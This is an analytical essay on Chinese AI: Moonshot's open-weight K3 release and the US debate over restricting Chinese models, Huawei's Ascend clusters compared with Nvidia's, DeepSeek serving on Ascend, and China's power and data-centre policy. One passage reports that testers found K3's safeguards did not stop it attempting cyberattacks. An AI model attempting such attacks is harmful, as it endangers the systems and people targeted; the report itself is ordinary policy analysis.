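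The timing of K3's release gives this view only limited support. Moonshot promised the parameters on launch day, before it ran short of capacity, so the rush of subscribers cannot have caused the decision. A long-standing shortage could have caused it, since the company had published its earlier models too. For K3.1 Pro, Moonshot promised the parameters within 12 days of launch, about the same interval as before, even though its revenue had grown and its chip supply had probably improved. OpenAI, Google and Nvidia also publish models despite having plenty of chips, as Meta did for years.

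Other motives explain publishing the model as well or better. Chelsey Tam of Morningstar said that many organisations want to run a model on their own machines to keep control of sensitive data. A Chinese company has particular reason to offer that, because foreign customers may not trust it with their data. Moonshot charged high prices for K3 and attracted more customers than it could serve, so Ball's claim that people won't pay for Chinese models does not hold for K3. Publishing probably costs Chinese companies less in lost sales, because they lack the compute to serve some of those customers anyway.

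Few users have the hardware to run K3 themselves, so most will reach it through cloud companies. Alibaba's cloud division announced that its own AI chips could run K3, and a computing platform based on Huawei's Ascend 910C was also adapted to it. The release therefore also gave Chinese chipmakers a strong model to offer.

### The American debate over restricting Chinese models

Ball called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because, in this view, they reduce the profits that pay for further investment in AI. OpenAI competes with Moonshot. The usage figures so far are evidence against this view. Taboga estimates that weekly use on OpenRouter rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64% to 23% of that use, but the number of tokens they processed there rose nearly fortyfold.

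Few participants in the debate wanted an outright ban. Ball dismissed the idea and predicted that the government would instead create doubt, for example by having the Federal Reserve warn banks about possible hidden flaws in Chinese models. Regulated companies would then avoid the models without any new law. The disclosure rule that the Trump administration was considering in November would work similarly. According to *White House* (Stan, 2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued for embracing Chinese AI. Nvidia gains when open models spread because it sells chips to whoever runs them.

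On 24 July Nvidia and many other American technology companies, including most of the AI laboratories, published an open letter defending open-weight models. A week earlier Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, had told Axios that American laboratories were "clearly worried" and were lobbying Washington against such models. His claim is hard to reconcile with the letter, unless the laboratories want to stop Chinese competitors while staying free to publish their own models.

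Security is a stronger reason for restrictions than lost profits. The British and American testers found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, and no company can withdraw a model once others have downloaded it. In response to such concerns, Moonshot removed material related to hacking from K3.1 Pro's training data. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without these precautions.

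Taboga recommends separate rules for models that a Chinese company runs on its own servers and copies that a Western company runs locally. The first exposes customers' data to a provider subject to Chinese law. A local copy avoids this, though the model may still contain flaws or biases. The No Adversarial AI Act would bar federal agencies from using Chinese AI in either form, with some exceptions, but Congress had not passed it by August.

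Bessent had meanwhile threatened to put companies that distil American models on the Entity List, the register of foreign companies that need a licence to receive American technology. A listing could cut Moonshot off from American chips and cloud services, worsening its chip shortage. K3's parameters would remain available, so customers Moonshot could no longer serve could go to American cloud companies that run the model.

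## Huawei's AI clusters, which use more power to offset weaker chips

Chinese developers that cannot get enough Nvidia chips usually turn to Huawei, the telecoms and electronics company that leads China's AI chip industry. Its Ascend chips are much slower than Nvidia's, so since 2025 it has sold them in clusters of hundreds, wired closely enough to work as one machine. A cluster needs several times as many chips as an Nvidia system to do the same amount of computing, and usually more electricity. The clusters seem to suit China because it has cheap electricity to spare, but they also require many chips and a lot of memory, and China is short of both.

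### How weak chips can stand in for a strong one

To produce a token, a model multiplies a list of numbers by large tables of parameters. Several chips can split this work by each taking part of a table and then combining their results. Suppose a step takes one strong chip 10 milliseconds and one weak chip 30. Six weak chips would finish their shares in 5 milliseconds, twice as fast as the strong chip. If combining the results takes another 3 milliseconds, the group needs 8 in total and is only 25% faster, so communication removes three-quarters of its speed advantage.

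Faster links reduce that loss. Engineers call a group of chips that share the fastest links a scale-up domain. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 connects 72 Blackwell GPUs in one domain, while Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910C chips, the company's best in 2025.

Mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek's suit large groups of linked chips. With more chips, each one holds fewer experts, so it spends less time fetching parameters and has more memory left for users' conversations. The chips have to exchange data constantly, but most of the messages are tiny, and Epoch AI's analysis of Huawei's chip plans cites a Huawei figure that 96% are two bytes long. The speed of sending many small messages depends more on how quickly a chip can start each one than on how much data its links can carry. That helps Huawei, because CloudMatrix's links carry less than half as much data per chip as Nvidia's.

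### CloudMatrix 384 against Nvidia's NVL72

The best-known comparison of the two systems, SemiAnalysis's *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), estimated that Huawei's system was faster in total but far less efficient. *Optimizing inference engine for large MoE language models* (Tan, 2025), a slide presentation by a Huawei engineer, gives the same chip count and peak speeds.

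| Measure | CloudMatrix 384 relative to GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|
| Number of chips | 384 ÷ 72 = 5.3 |
| Peak speed, petaflops (quadrillion operations a second) | 300 ÷ 180 = 1.67 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes a second | 1,229 ÷ 576 = 2.1 |
| Memory capacity | 3.6 |
| Power | 4.1 |
| Power per chip | 4.1 ÷ 5.3 = 0.77 |
| Power per unit of peak speed | 4.1 ÷ 1.67 = 2.5 |

Accounts of the power ratio differ slightly. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gave Huawei's system 2.3 times lower performance per watt, which corresponds to about 3.9 times the power for 1.67 times the compute. With either figure, the CloudMatrix uses more than twice as much electricity per operation as Nvidia's system.

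Each Ascend 910C drew about three-quarters as much power as a Blackwell GPU but ran at less than a third of its speed. To match the speed of one NVL72, Huawei would have needed 230 of its chips and about 2.5 times as much power. The difference in power use was smaller for work that depends on memory, as inference often does. Huawei's system used 1.9 times as much power as Nvidia's for each unit of memory bandwidth, and 1.2 times as much for each unit of memory capacity.

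Patel and colleagues argued that China could easily accept the higher power use because it was short of silicon but not of power. The Next Platform's *The Separate But Equal AI Realms Of China And The US* described the tradeoff similarly: "China buys more electricity, America buys more density and efficiency." But by the arithmetic above, China also needed more hardware, since each CloudMatrix used 5.3 times the chips and 3.6 times the memory for 1.67 times the computing. Spare electricity let Huawei run inefficient chips but didn't reduce the number it needed.

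### Optical links and failures

Nvidia connects the 72 GPUs in its rack with copper cables, which are cheap and use little power but work only over short distances. A CloudMatrix fills 16 racks, 12 holding 32 chips each and four holding switches, so Huawei had to use optical fibre between them. Optical transceivers at each end turn electrical signals into light and back. The system needs 6,912 of them, or 18 for every Ascend chip.

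In 2022 Nvidia announced a similar system that would link 256 H100s with optical connections, then dropped the plan because the system was too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. If each of a CloudMatrix's 6,912 transceivers had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in a given month, about seven would fail each month, and the chance of a month without any failure would be roughly 0.1%. Operators therefore need spare links and software that can route data around a broken one within moments. Patel and colleagues counted that kind of software among China's strengths.

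Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, joins 8,192 chips. At that size, according to Epoch AI, Huawei can no longer give every chip a full-speed connection to every other. It groups 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the system, and data travelling between distant chips has to share busier links. A model runs well on this system only if its software keeps the heaviest traffic between nearby chips. Huawei advertises a bandwidth of two terabytes a second per chip, which probably counts both directions, so each chip can send about one. That is the rate at which a chip can put data into the network, and the data may reach a distant chip more slowly.

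Huawei's marketing shows how much the approach relies on using more chips. Convequity's *Huawei Ascend AI Chip Roadmap & System level performance data* reports Huawei's claim that the SuperPoD has 56.8 times as many chips as Nvidia's planned NVL144 and 6.7 times the computing power. The 144 in Nvidia's name counts the two pieces of silicon in each GPU separately, so the ratio is about 114 when counting whole GPUs. By these figures, each Ascend has about a seventeenth of the speed of a GPU from Rubin, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell. Epoch AI independently expects a gap of 17.5 times by next year.

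### The Ascend 950

Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same processor but different memory. The 950PR has 128 gigabytes of slower memory and suits prefill, the stage in which a model processes the user's input. Prefill takes a lot of arithmetic but moves relatively little data. The 950DT has 144 gigabytes of faster memory and suits decoding, the stage in which the model generates its answer. Memory speed matters most in decoding.

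Epoch AI compares the 950 with Nvidia's B300, the 2025 version of Blackwell. The B300's peak speed in 4-bit arithmetic is 13.5 petaflops, almost seven times the 950's 2 petaflops. Its memory bandwidth is 8 terabytes a second, twice the 950DT's 4.

Epoch AI assumes a price of about $40,000 for Nvidia's B300 and $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT, which has no published price. At those prices, a dollar buys 3.4 times as much arithmetic from Nvidia but the same memory bandwidth from either company. On these figures, the 950DT could be a reasonable purchase for decoding but would be a poor one for training. The assumed price of the 950DT may be too high, though. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that the company forecast about $12 billion in AI processor sales this year, an average of only $8,000 for each of the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects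 it to make. That average includes older, cheaper chips and may leave out chips that Huawei keeps for its own cloud service, so it doesn't establish what a 950DT costs.

### Factory yields and the memory shortage

Nvidia's chips come from TSMC in Taiwan, the world's most advanced chipmaker. Export controls have pushed Huawei towards SMIC, China's leading foundry. SMIC cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, so its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin.

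SMIC also wastes more silicon. A factory makes many chips on each wafer, and a single flaw can ruin one, so large chips fail more often than small ones. Epoch AI illustrates this with a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres. If 70% of those work, which is only an assumption, the share of working chips at any other size is roughly 0.7 raised to the power of (area ÷ 137). That gives a yield of 18% for each of the two processor pieces in the Ascend 910C, which measured about 665 square millimetres, and 35% for those in the Ascend 950, which measure about 400. By shrinking the pieces, Huawei would get about twice as much working silicon from each wafer, though each processor would be smaller. Huawei has made similar compromises before. CSET found that it had reduced the number of active cores in the Ascend 910B, probably because of poor yields or limited capacity at SMIC.

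Foreign suppliers had sustained Huawei's earlier output. Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through Sophgo despite restrictions, and Patel and colleagues estimated that these could supply more than a million 910Cs. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that this stock would run out within nine months and that SMIC would have enough capacity to take over by then. Making millions of Ascend dies a month would take at most 20,000 wafers, and SMIC's advanced lines could handle at least 45,000.

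High-bandwidth memory has replaced processors as the main limit. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the American ban of December 2024 took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share this year. Its estimate of the company's 2026 production depends on finding memory for each chip:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
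| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled foreign HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only 16% of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese HBM. The smuggling estimate is based on unexplained revenue at two Samsung distributors, and Epoch AI calls it highly speculative. Other estimates of chip output are lower. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* cites industry estimates that CXMT, China's main memory maker, is having poor results in packaging HBM, which would limit the whole 950 series to a few hundred thousand chips this year.

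Nvidia should sell about 5.9 million chips in 2026, four times as many as Huawei makes, and Nvidia's chips are much faster on average. Measured in H100-equivalents, Nvidia's total is 23 million and Huawei's is 880,000, less than 4% of Nvidia's.

More Chinese memory will help Huawei, but probably not enough for it to catch up with Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM this year as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from 2.7 to 9 times. The total gap in computing power, which is the product of these two ratios, would therefore shrink only from about 200 times to 100. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories could supply, which Epoch AI thinks implausible, it would produce only about 11% as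 much computing power as Nvidia.

Huawei compares least favourably with Nvidia on arithmetic. Its 2028 output using Chinese HBM would be 1% of Nvidia's by that measure, but 3.2% by memory bandwidth. Banks are more optimistic about Huawei's position in China. According to World Journal's *德銀估：DeepSeek在華為昇騰上毛利率達80%*, JPMorgan expects Chinese chips to meet about 80% of China's demand for AI infrastructure by 2028, up from 40% in 2025. Both forecasts could be right, since Chinese chips can supply most of a domestic market that remains small by American standards.

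Electricity is not the obstacle to Huawei's AI clusters. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) puts the draw of 16,000 Ascend chips in CloudMatrix systems at about 23 megawatts. At that rate, all 1.5 million chips of 2026 would need about 2.2 gigawatts, a small addition to the 16 gigawatts that China's data centres averaged in 2024.

### Running DeepSeek V4 on Ascend

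*DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, SemiAnalysis, 2026) reports that DeepSeek has served part of its V4 traffic on Huawei chips since the day it released the model. Huawei and Nvidia were the only chipmakers whose software ran V4 properly on the first day. AMD's chips at first gave each user one or two tokens a second, and its engineers needed 26 days to make them a hundred times faster. When DeepSeek released V3 and R1, only Nvidia's software worked immediately.

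On 21 October SemiAnalysis published "The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis", in which Bryan Shan and Dylan Patel timed individual operations on the 950PR and analysed V4.1-Flash and DeepSeek's software for Ascend. Shan and colleagues also studied a timeline of V4-Flash running on 16 Ascend 950DTs. The chips did much of their communication while they were still computing, which reduces the waiting that makes large clusters inefficient. The article did not compare speeds with Nvidia, but SemiAnalysis said it would later run the same tests on both companies' chips.

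The most useful measurements come from DeepSeek. On 1 December it published the code it uses to run V4.1-Flash on the 950DT, along with about two hours of data from live traffic and the same figures for an unnamed competitor. 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元*, says the competitor is probably Nvidia's B200 or GB200, because DeepSeek's software lists Blackwell chips among its requirements.

At 80% load and off-peak prices, each Ascend chip generated 118 yuan of revenue an hour, 37% of the 318 yuan from each Nvidia chip. DeepSeek applied the same prices to both, so revenue serves as a single measure of tokens read and written. By that measure, about 2.7 Ascends did the work of one Nvidia chip. The Ascends took a median of 277 milliseconds to begin an answer, compared with 205 for the Nvidia chips, a difference few users would notice.

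That is better than DeepSeek's own rule of thumb. In a talk to investors that leaked in July, Liang Wenfeng said that four Ascend 950s equalled one GB300. The true number depends on the job, as Cunningham concluded after estimating several of them separately:

| Measure | Ascend 950DTs per Nvidia Blackwell chip | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth on paper | 2 | Epoch AI |
| Writing V4.1-Flash's answers, live traffic | 2.4 | World Journal |
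| Revenue from V4.1-Flash, live traffic | 2.7 | 赵 |
| Reading input | 3 | TecnoAndroid |
| 4-bit arithmetic on paper | 6.75 | Epoch AI |
| Training, estimated | 8 to 10 | Cunningham |

Much of the performance comes from software. TecnoAndroid reports that DeepSeek increased the 950DT's output 2.75 times, partly by spreading the model's experts over 64 chips instead of 32. Large scale-up domains help by letting a model spread its experts over more chips in this way.

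DeepSeek's conditions were unusually favourable. The average request had about 98,000 tokens of input, and the servers found 97.2% of input in their cache, so the chips did little processing of new text, the part of inference where the Ascend is weakest. DeepSeek designed the model with Huawei's chips in mind, and its engineers understand those chips better than almost anyone outside Huawei. The code it published leaves out the system that manages the cache and the schedulers that separate reading input from writing output. Other companies will probably get less from the same hardware for a while.

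### What cheap electricity can offset

Chips cost far more than the electricity they use. Shan and colleagues estimate that a data centre must provide 2.17 kilowatts for each B200, including cooling and other overheads, or about 19,000 kilowatt-hours a year. Cunningham estimates that the 950DT uses about as much energy per token as the GB300, so the Ascends that replace one Blackwell chip should use a similar amount of electricity. The calculation below uses these figures and Epoch AI's prices, and assumes that a chip lasts four years and that electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour in the United States and 5 cents in China.

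| Yearly cost of the same inference work | One Blackwell chip | 2.7 Ascend 950DTs |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | $10,000 | $13,500 |
| Electricity | $1,520 | $950 |
| Total | $11,520 | $14,450 |
| Electricity's share | 13% | 7% |

Cheaper Chinese power saves $570 a year here, but the Ascends cost $3,500 more. Huawei's chips would be more expensive even if electricity were free. Cutting the price of the 950DT by 25%, to $15,000, would save $3,375 and make them cheaper than Nvidia's. If Cunningham's energy estimate is wrong and the Ascends need 2.5 times the electricity, as the 910C did, China's power bill rises to about $2,400, or 15% of the total, which is still small compared with the cost of the chips.

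The table leaves out servers, networks and buildings, which would reduce electricity's share further. Deutsche Bank's estimate of DeepSeek's gross margin on the 950DT, about 80% according to World Journal, provides a rough check. With revenue of $17.60 per chip-hour, that margin implies costs of around $3.50. A chip drawing 1.4 kilowatts at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour would use 7 cents of electricity an hour, or 2% of those costs. The bank regards 80% as a ceiling for other companies, since DeepSeek may pay Huawei less than they do.

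For a company that can't get Blackwell chips, whether an Ascend earns more than it costs matters more than how it compares with Nvidia's chips. By DeepSeek's figures, an Ascend earns several times its cost, so Chinese companies have good reason to run every one they can get. Cheap power makes each one slightly more profitable. It matters more for old chips, because an owner who has already paid for a 910C compares its revenue mainly with its running costs. The 910C also uses more energy, three times as much per token as the 950DT by Cunningham's estimate.

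### Training on Ascend

Reports about training on Huawei's Ascend chips conflict, partly because "training" covers several stages. Pre-training, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens, takes the most computation and requires every chip to exchange updates at each step. Later stages, such as reinforcement learning, consist largely of running the model to produce answers, which the Ascend does fairly well. Reuters reported that DeepSeek had used Ascends for some of V4's training, but Huawei did not specify the stage in its announcement. Cunningham concludes that Huawei's chips could have done much of the later work, but that no public evidence shows they did the pre-training.

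According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek had earlier tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips, but it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. Huawei's software, CANN, had a poor reputation among developers. TechRadar's *Huawei and DeepSeek release open source AI tools* reports one Huawei researcher's complaint that it made Ascends difficult and unstable to use. In the autumn DeepSeek published tools to make Ascends easier to program, but it tested the tools on experimental hardware that Huawei does not distribute publicly. Exame's *DeepSeek ajuda Huawei a desenhar chips* (2026) points out that tests of such components do not show how well a whole model would train.

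The strongest evidence that Chinese chips can handle pre-training comes from Meituan, a Chinese delivery company. It says it trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators without ever having to return to an earlier saved version. Cunningham checked whether this was plausible. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, and LongCat used about 48 billion active parameters and 35 trillion tokens, so the run needed about 10²⁵ operations. Meituan said its chips had less memory than an H800, which suggests they were Huawei's older Ascend 910B or something similar. If those chips reached 30% of their peak speed, as Huawei has reported for one of its own models, the run would have taken about 33 days.

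The account is consistent, but Meituan has not published the run's duration, failure rate or efficiency. LongCat also performs well below the leading models. It shows that a large run on Chinese chips is possible, but not how much one costs compared with a run on Nvidia chips.

Cunningham estimates that a stronger model, the size of Kimi K3, would take about 49 days to pre-train on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs, with a range of 33 to 146 days depending on failures and efficiency. The same number of GB300s could in theory finish in five days. A laboratory also needs to test designs and data beforehand, and the final run may be a fifth or less of the total computing used.

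Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* expected Chinese developers to keep training on Western chips when they could get them. Deutsche Bank and TecnoAndroid say DeepSeek still does this. That may change soon. According to Exame, The Information reported in October that DeepSeek planned to start training on Huawei's 950DT at the end of 2026. Huawei expects its systems to be used more widely for training in 2027.

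According to GameStar's *»Nvidia schaufelt sich sein eigenes Grab«*, Liang told investors that training a model to match the largest American ones would take about 200,000 Ascend 950s or 50,000 GB300s, not counting chips for research. Huawei was then supplying DeepSeek with about 16,000 chips, a limit Liang blamed on Huawei's production. Yeniçağ's *DeepSeek ve Huawei yapay zeka çip tasarımında güçlerini birleştiriyor* reported in October that DeepSeek planned a data centre with at least 160,000 950DTs. That is half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year, which would leave the other half for every other Chinese company that wants them.

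## China's electricity and data centre policy

Huawei's power-hungry clusters suit China, which generated about 2.4 times as much electricity as the United States in 2025. The Chinese government is trying to turn that advantage into computing power. It steers new data centres towards the sunny and windy west, connects some of them directly to solar farms, and helps pay the power bills of those that run Chinese chips. Xinhua's *China leverages green power to fuel computing boom* (2026) reports that the government's 2026 annual work report listed the joint development of computing and electricity among its infrastructure priorities for the first time. Xinhua is the state news agency, so its articles are better evidence of what Beijing wants than of how well the policy works.

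China approved its 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets targets for 2026 to 2030, in March 2026, according to Exame's *China prepara plano de R$ 1,53 trilhão para expandir data centers* (2026). *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports a goal of 1,500 GW of new generating capacity by 2030, two-thirds of it renewable. That is more than the European Union's entire installed capacity. China also aims to get 25% of its energy from non-fossil sources by then, up from 21.7%, and to cut carbon emissions per unit of GDP by 17%, according to Agora Energy China's *China's energy transition and climate status report 2026* (2026).

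### Moving computing west

Most of China's internet users live in the east, while the best sites for wind and solar farms are in the north and west. The "East Data, West Computing" programme, launched in February 2022, created eight national computing hubs to bridge that distance. Four serve the populous regions around Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Chengdu, and the others are in Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia. Planners want to send work that can wait, such as model training and backups, to the west and keep services that need an instant reply near their users. Building and running a data centre in the west costs 50% to 70% of what it does in the east, according to *The Race to Power AI* (2026) in the state magazine Beijing Review.

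Distance matters less for AI than for many other services. Light needs about 10 milliseconds to travel through 2,000 kilometres of optical fibre, so sending a question west and the answer back adds around 20 milliseconds. DeepSeek's Huawei servers take a median of 277 milliseconds to begin an answer, so a chatbot user would not notice the extra delay, though a stock trader would.

China also sends large amounts of electricity east. Li (2026), in the state-run *Global Times* article *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals*, counts 43 ultra-high-voltage lines and more than 380 GW of transmission capacity between regions, equal to nearly a quarter of national peak demand. One 1,287-mile line, from dams in Sichuan to the coastal province of Jiangsu, took less than three years to build. Kalra, Wang and Arciniegas Rueda (2025), in the RAND working paper *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with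 Geopolitical Insight*, explain that state companies bore the cost of such lines and that Beijing made eastern provinces take western power whether or not it was the cheapest available.

Even this network cannot carry all of China's wind and solar power. Agora reports that Chinese grids used less than 95% of what was available in 2025, the lowest share in five years. Wind and solar output was about 2,300 terawatt-hours, so at least 120 terawatt-hours were wasted, about 70% of what all of China's data centres used that year. Ye (2025), in *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres*, adds that provinces still find it hard to trade green power with one another because its supply varies and long-distance transmission is expensive. A data centre next to a solar farm can use power that would otherwise be wasted, which is a good reason to build there even if western land and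 labour were no cheaper.

### Solar farms wired to data centres in Zhongwei

The first large test of this idea is in Zhongwei, a city in Ningxia. On 2 May 2026 the state-owned power company China Datang formally opened a 500-megawatt solar farm there to supply a cluster of data centres. Four dedicated 110-kilovolt lines carry its output to new computing halls without using the public grid, according to pv magazine's *China Datang brings online 500 MW solar farm* (2026). The data centres buy the rest of their power from other generators under market contracts.

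Datang expects the solar farm to produce 970 gigawatt-hours a year, an average of 111 megawatts. That is 22% of the farm's top output and about half of the cluster's current demand. Datang planned to add 1.5 gigawatts of wind power in September, along with storage. Wind and solar together should then generate 4.3 terawatt-hours a year, almost twice the 2.29 terawatt-hours the data centres should need. That need is equivalent to a constant load of 261 megawatts, so Datang is building nearly eight megawatts of wind and solar for every megawatt of load. The data centres will still depend on storage or the power market on a calm night.

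The Chinese government requires new data centres in its hubs to get at least 80% of their electricity from green power. One China Mobile facility in Zhongwei had passed that share by August, Xinhua reported, but most existing data centres fall far short. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that coal generates about 70% of the electricity that China's data centres use, since most of them are in the east, where coal dominates the grid.

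Announced projects are a poor guide to what companies will build. In April the solar operator Jinko Power agreed to develop a 1 GW data centre in Zhongwei for 24.5 billion yuan ($3.4 billion), far more than its cash holdings. The Shanghai Stock Exchange sent it a regulatory letter the same evening. According to press reports recounted in pv magazine's *Jinko Power enters data center business with 1 GW project in China* (2026), the exchange doubted that the company could fund the project. Jinko warned that it might change or abandon the plan.

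### Rules and subsidies that favour Chinese chips

China has long regulated how efficiently data centres use power. Its usual measure, power usage effectiveness, is a site's total electricity use divided by the amount that reaches the computers. Ye reports that the national average fell from 1.54 to 1.48 in a year and that the government wanted large sites to reach 1.25 by 2025. A site with a 100-megawatt supply can run 68 megawatts of computers at 1.48 and 80 at 1.25.

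In March 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, was advising companies to use only chips that met strict efficiency requirements in new or expanded data centres. Nvidia's H20, a slower chip designed for China, did not meet them. According to Harici's *Beijing's energy rules threaten Nvidia H20 chip sales in China*, which relayed the report, companies that broke the rules risked inspections and fines, but officials were not enforcing them strictly. Some companies avoided the rules by installing H20s in existing buildings. Nvidia prepared a version that would comply, though the changes would probably have made it less efficient and harder to sell.

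The H20's failure is odd because Chinese chips use 30% to 50% more electricity than it does, according to experts cited in TechChannel News' *China cuts data centre energy costs to rev up homegrown chip adoption*. The two comparisons probably measure different things. Nvidia slowed the H20's arithmetic to satisfy American rules but left its memory fast, so the chip performs few operations per watt on paper but can still run models well, because that depends heavily on memory.

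In September 2025 Beijing banned purchases of certain Nvidia chips, according to Semafor's *China slashes big data centers' electric bills* (2025). Technology companies complained to regulators that Chinese replacements were raising their costs. Il Sole 24 Ore's *China, subsidies to reduce bills for those not using Nvidia Ai chips* reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia then offered to cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that ran on Chinese chips.

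A full subsidy halves the electricity bill, which more than cancels the cost of a Chinese chip's extra electricity. If the chip's bill is 30% to 50% higher than an H20's, halving it brings it to 65% to 75% of the H20's. But the subsidy offsets little of the difference in total cost. In the earlier comparison of one Nvidia Blackwell chip with the 2.7 Ascend 950DTs that replace it, the Ascends used $950 of electricity a year at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Halving that saves $475, about a sixth of the Ascends' $2,930 of extra cost. The subsidy addresses the companies' complaints about their bills, but few of them would choose an Ascend over a Blackwell because of it.

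In November 2025 Reuters reported that China had ordered new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Regulators told projects less than 30% complete to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, and said they would decide on projects further along case by case. Reuters' two sources did not know whether the guidance covered the whole country (*China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres*, Free Malaysia Today, 2025). The order could affect most Chinese data centres, since most have received some state money. At least one private developer in the north-west, which had planned to use Nvidia chips, put its project on hold.

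By June 2026 a still larger plan was in draft. Bloomberg reported that the planning agency wanted to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of data centres, run mostly by state telecoms companies. Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80% of the technology, including chips. The Decoder's *Beijing's $295 billion AI buildout would require 80 percent domestic chips* compares this with the roughly $725 billion that American technology companies plan to spend on AI in 2026 alone. Spread evenly, the Chinese plan comes to $59 billion a year, or 8% of the American total. However, it leaves out private companies such as Alibaba, and the money buys more because construction costs less in China.

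### How much electricity each country adds

According to official statistics, China has far more electricity than the United States and is adding it faster, though the size of its lead depends on the measure.

| 2025 | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity generated, terawatt-hours | 10,575 | about 4,500 | 2.4 |
| New generating capacity without batteries, GW | about 540 | 38 | 14 |
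| New wind and solar capacity, GW | 434 | up to 33 | at least 13 |
| Increase in wind and solar output, terawatt-hours | 465 | 97 | 4.8 |

The Chinese figures come from the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026) and, for wind and solar additions, from pv magazine India's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026). The American figures come from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026) puts additions at 53 GW, but that includes 15 GW of batteries, which store electricity rather than generate it. The Chinese capacity total excludes batteries. Even without the batteries, the two counts differ slightly, because China's includes rooftop solar panels and subtracts closed plants, while the American count does neither.

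Capacity is the most a plant can produce at any moment, and solar panels produce nothing at night. In 2025 China's solar panels generated about 13% of what they would have at full power all year, compared with 22% for wind turbines, 48% for coal and gas plants and about 90% for nuclear plants. At those rates, 315 GW of new solar panels supply an average of 40 GW and 119 GW of new wind turbines supply 26 GW. The 105 GW of new coal, gas, hydro and nuclear plants can supply another 50 GW, compared with 66 GW from about four times as much wind and solar capacity. China's 540 GW of additions would therefore supply an average of about 117 GW. Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026) reports that wind and solar made up 47% of the whole system's capacity and 22% of its output.

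Some figures for China's electricity growth probably contradict each other because writers confuse capacity with output. Kalra and colleagues say that since 2010 China has added an average of 50 GW a year and the United States only 1 GW. An essay in Mint by a Bocconi University teaching assistant says China added 429 GW in 2024. The 429 GW is capacity, while the 50 GW looks like growth in average output, which rose by 55 GW in China in 2025.

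China's generating capacity grew faster than demand in 2025. The average power plant ran for 3,119 hours, 312 fewer than the year before, according to Mysteel's *China's installed solar power capacity up 35.4% to 1.20 billion kilowatts* (2026). Coal, gas, hydro and nuclear plants alone could produce about 2,050 GW at the end of the year, while the industry forecasts peak demand of about 1,600 GW in late 2026. That margin is comfortable even though some plants are always under repair and dams run low in droughts. It depends on coal plants, which China kept building in 2025 to cover hours without sun or wind, even as they burned less coal.

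The gap in new capacity between China and the United States is likely to narrow. Sxcoal's *China 2026 H2 power demand to rise 5-6% YoY* (2026) reports an industry forecast that China will add about 400 GW in 2026. American developers plan 86 GW, including 24 GW of batteries. China's target of adding 1,500 GW over five years averages 300 GW a year, well below the pace of 2025.

Data centres use only a small part of this electricity. Estimates of their consumption in 2024 range from the IEA's 100 terawatt-hours to the 166 that Xinhua attributes to CAICT, a state think tank. Li reports 170 for 2025, or 1.6% of national demand, and an official projection of about 800 by 2030. To reach 800, consumption would have to grow by an average of 126 terawatt-hours a year, roughly a quarter of the growth in China's total generation in 2025. China could supply that, though data centres would compete with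 electric cars and factories for new power.

### Whether Chinese power is cheaper

Some sources say Chinese industry pays far less for electricity than American industry, and others say it pays slightly more. They seem to disagree mostly because they use different prices. Xie (2026), in *US-China AI war boils down to a contest over electricity*, puts the lifetime cost of Chinese solar power at about 2 US cents per kilowatt-hour and says that delivery from the western deserts to the eastern industrial belt can easily double it. A factory's bill also covers local networks and backup plants for when the sun or wind fails. Chinese power therefore looks very cheap when judged by its cost at a western solar farm, but may not when judged by an average industrial tariff or the price in an eastern city.

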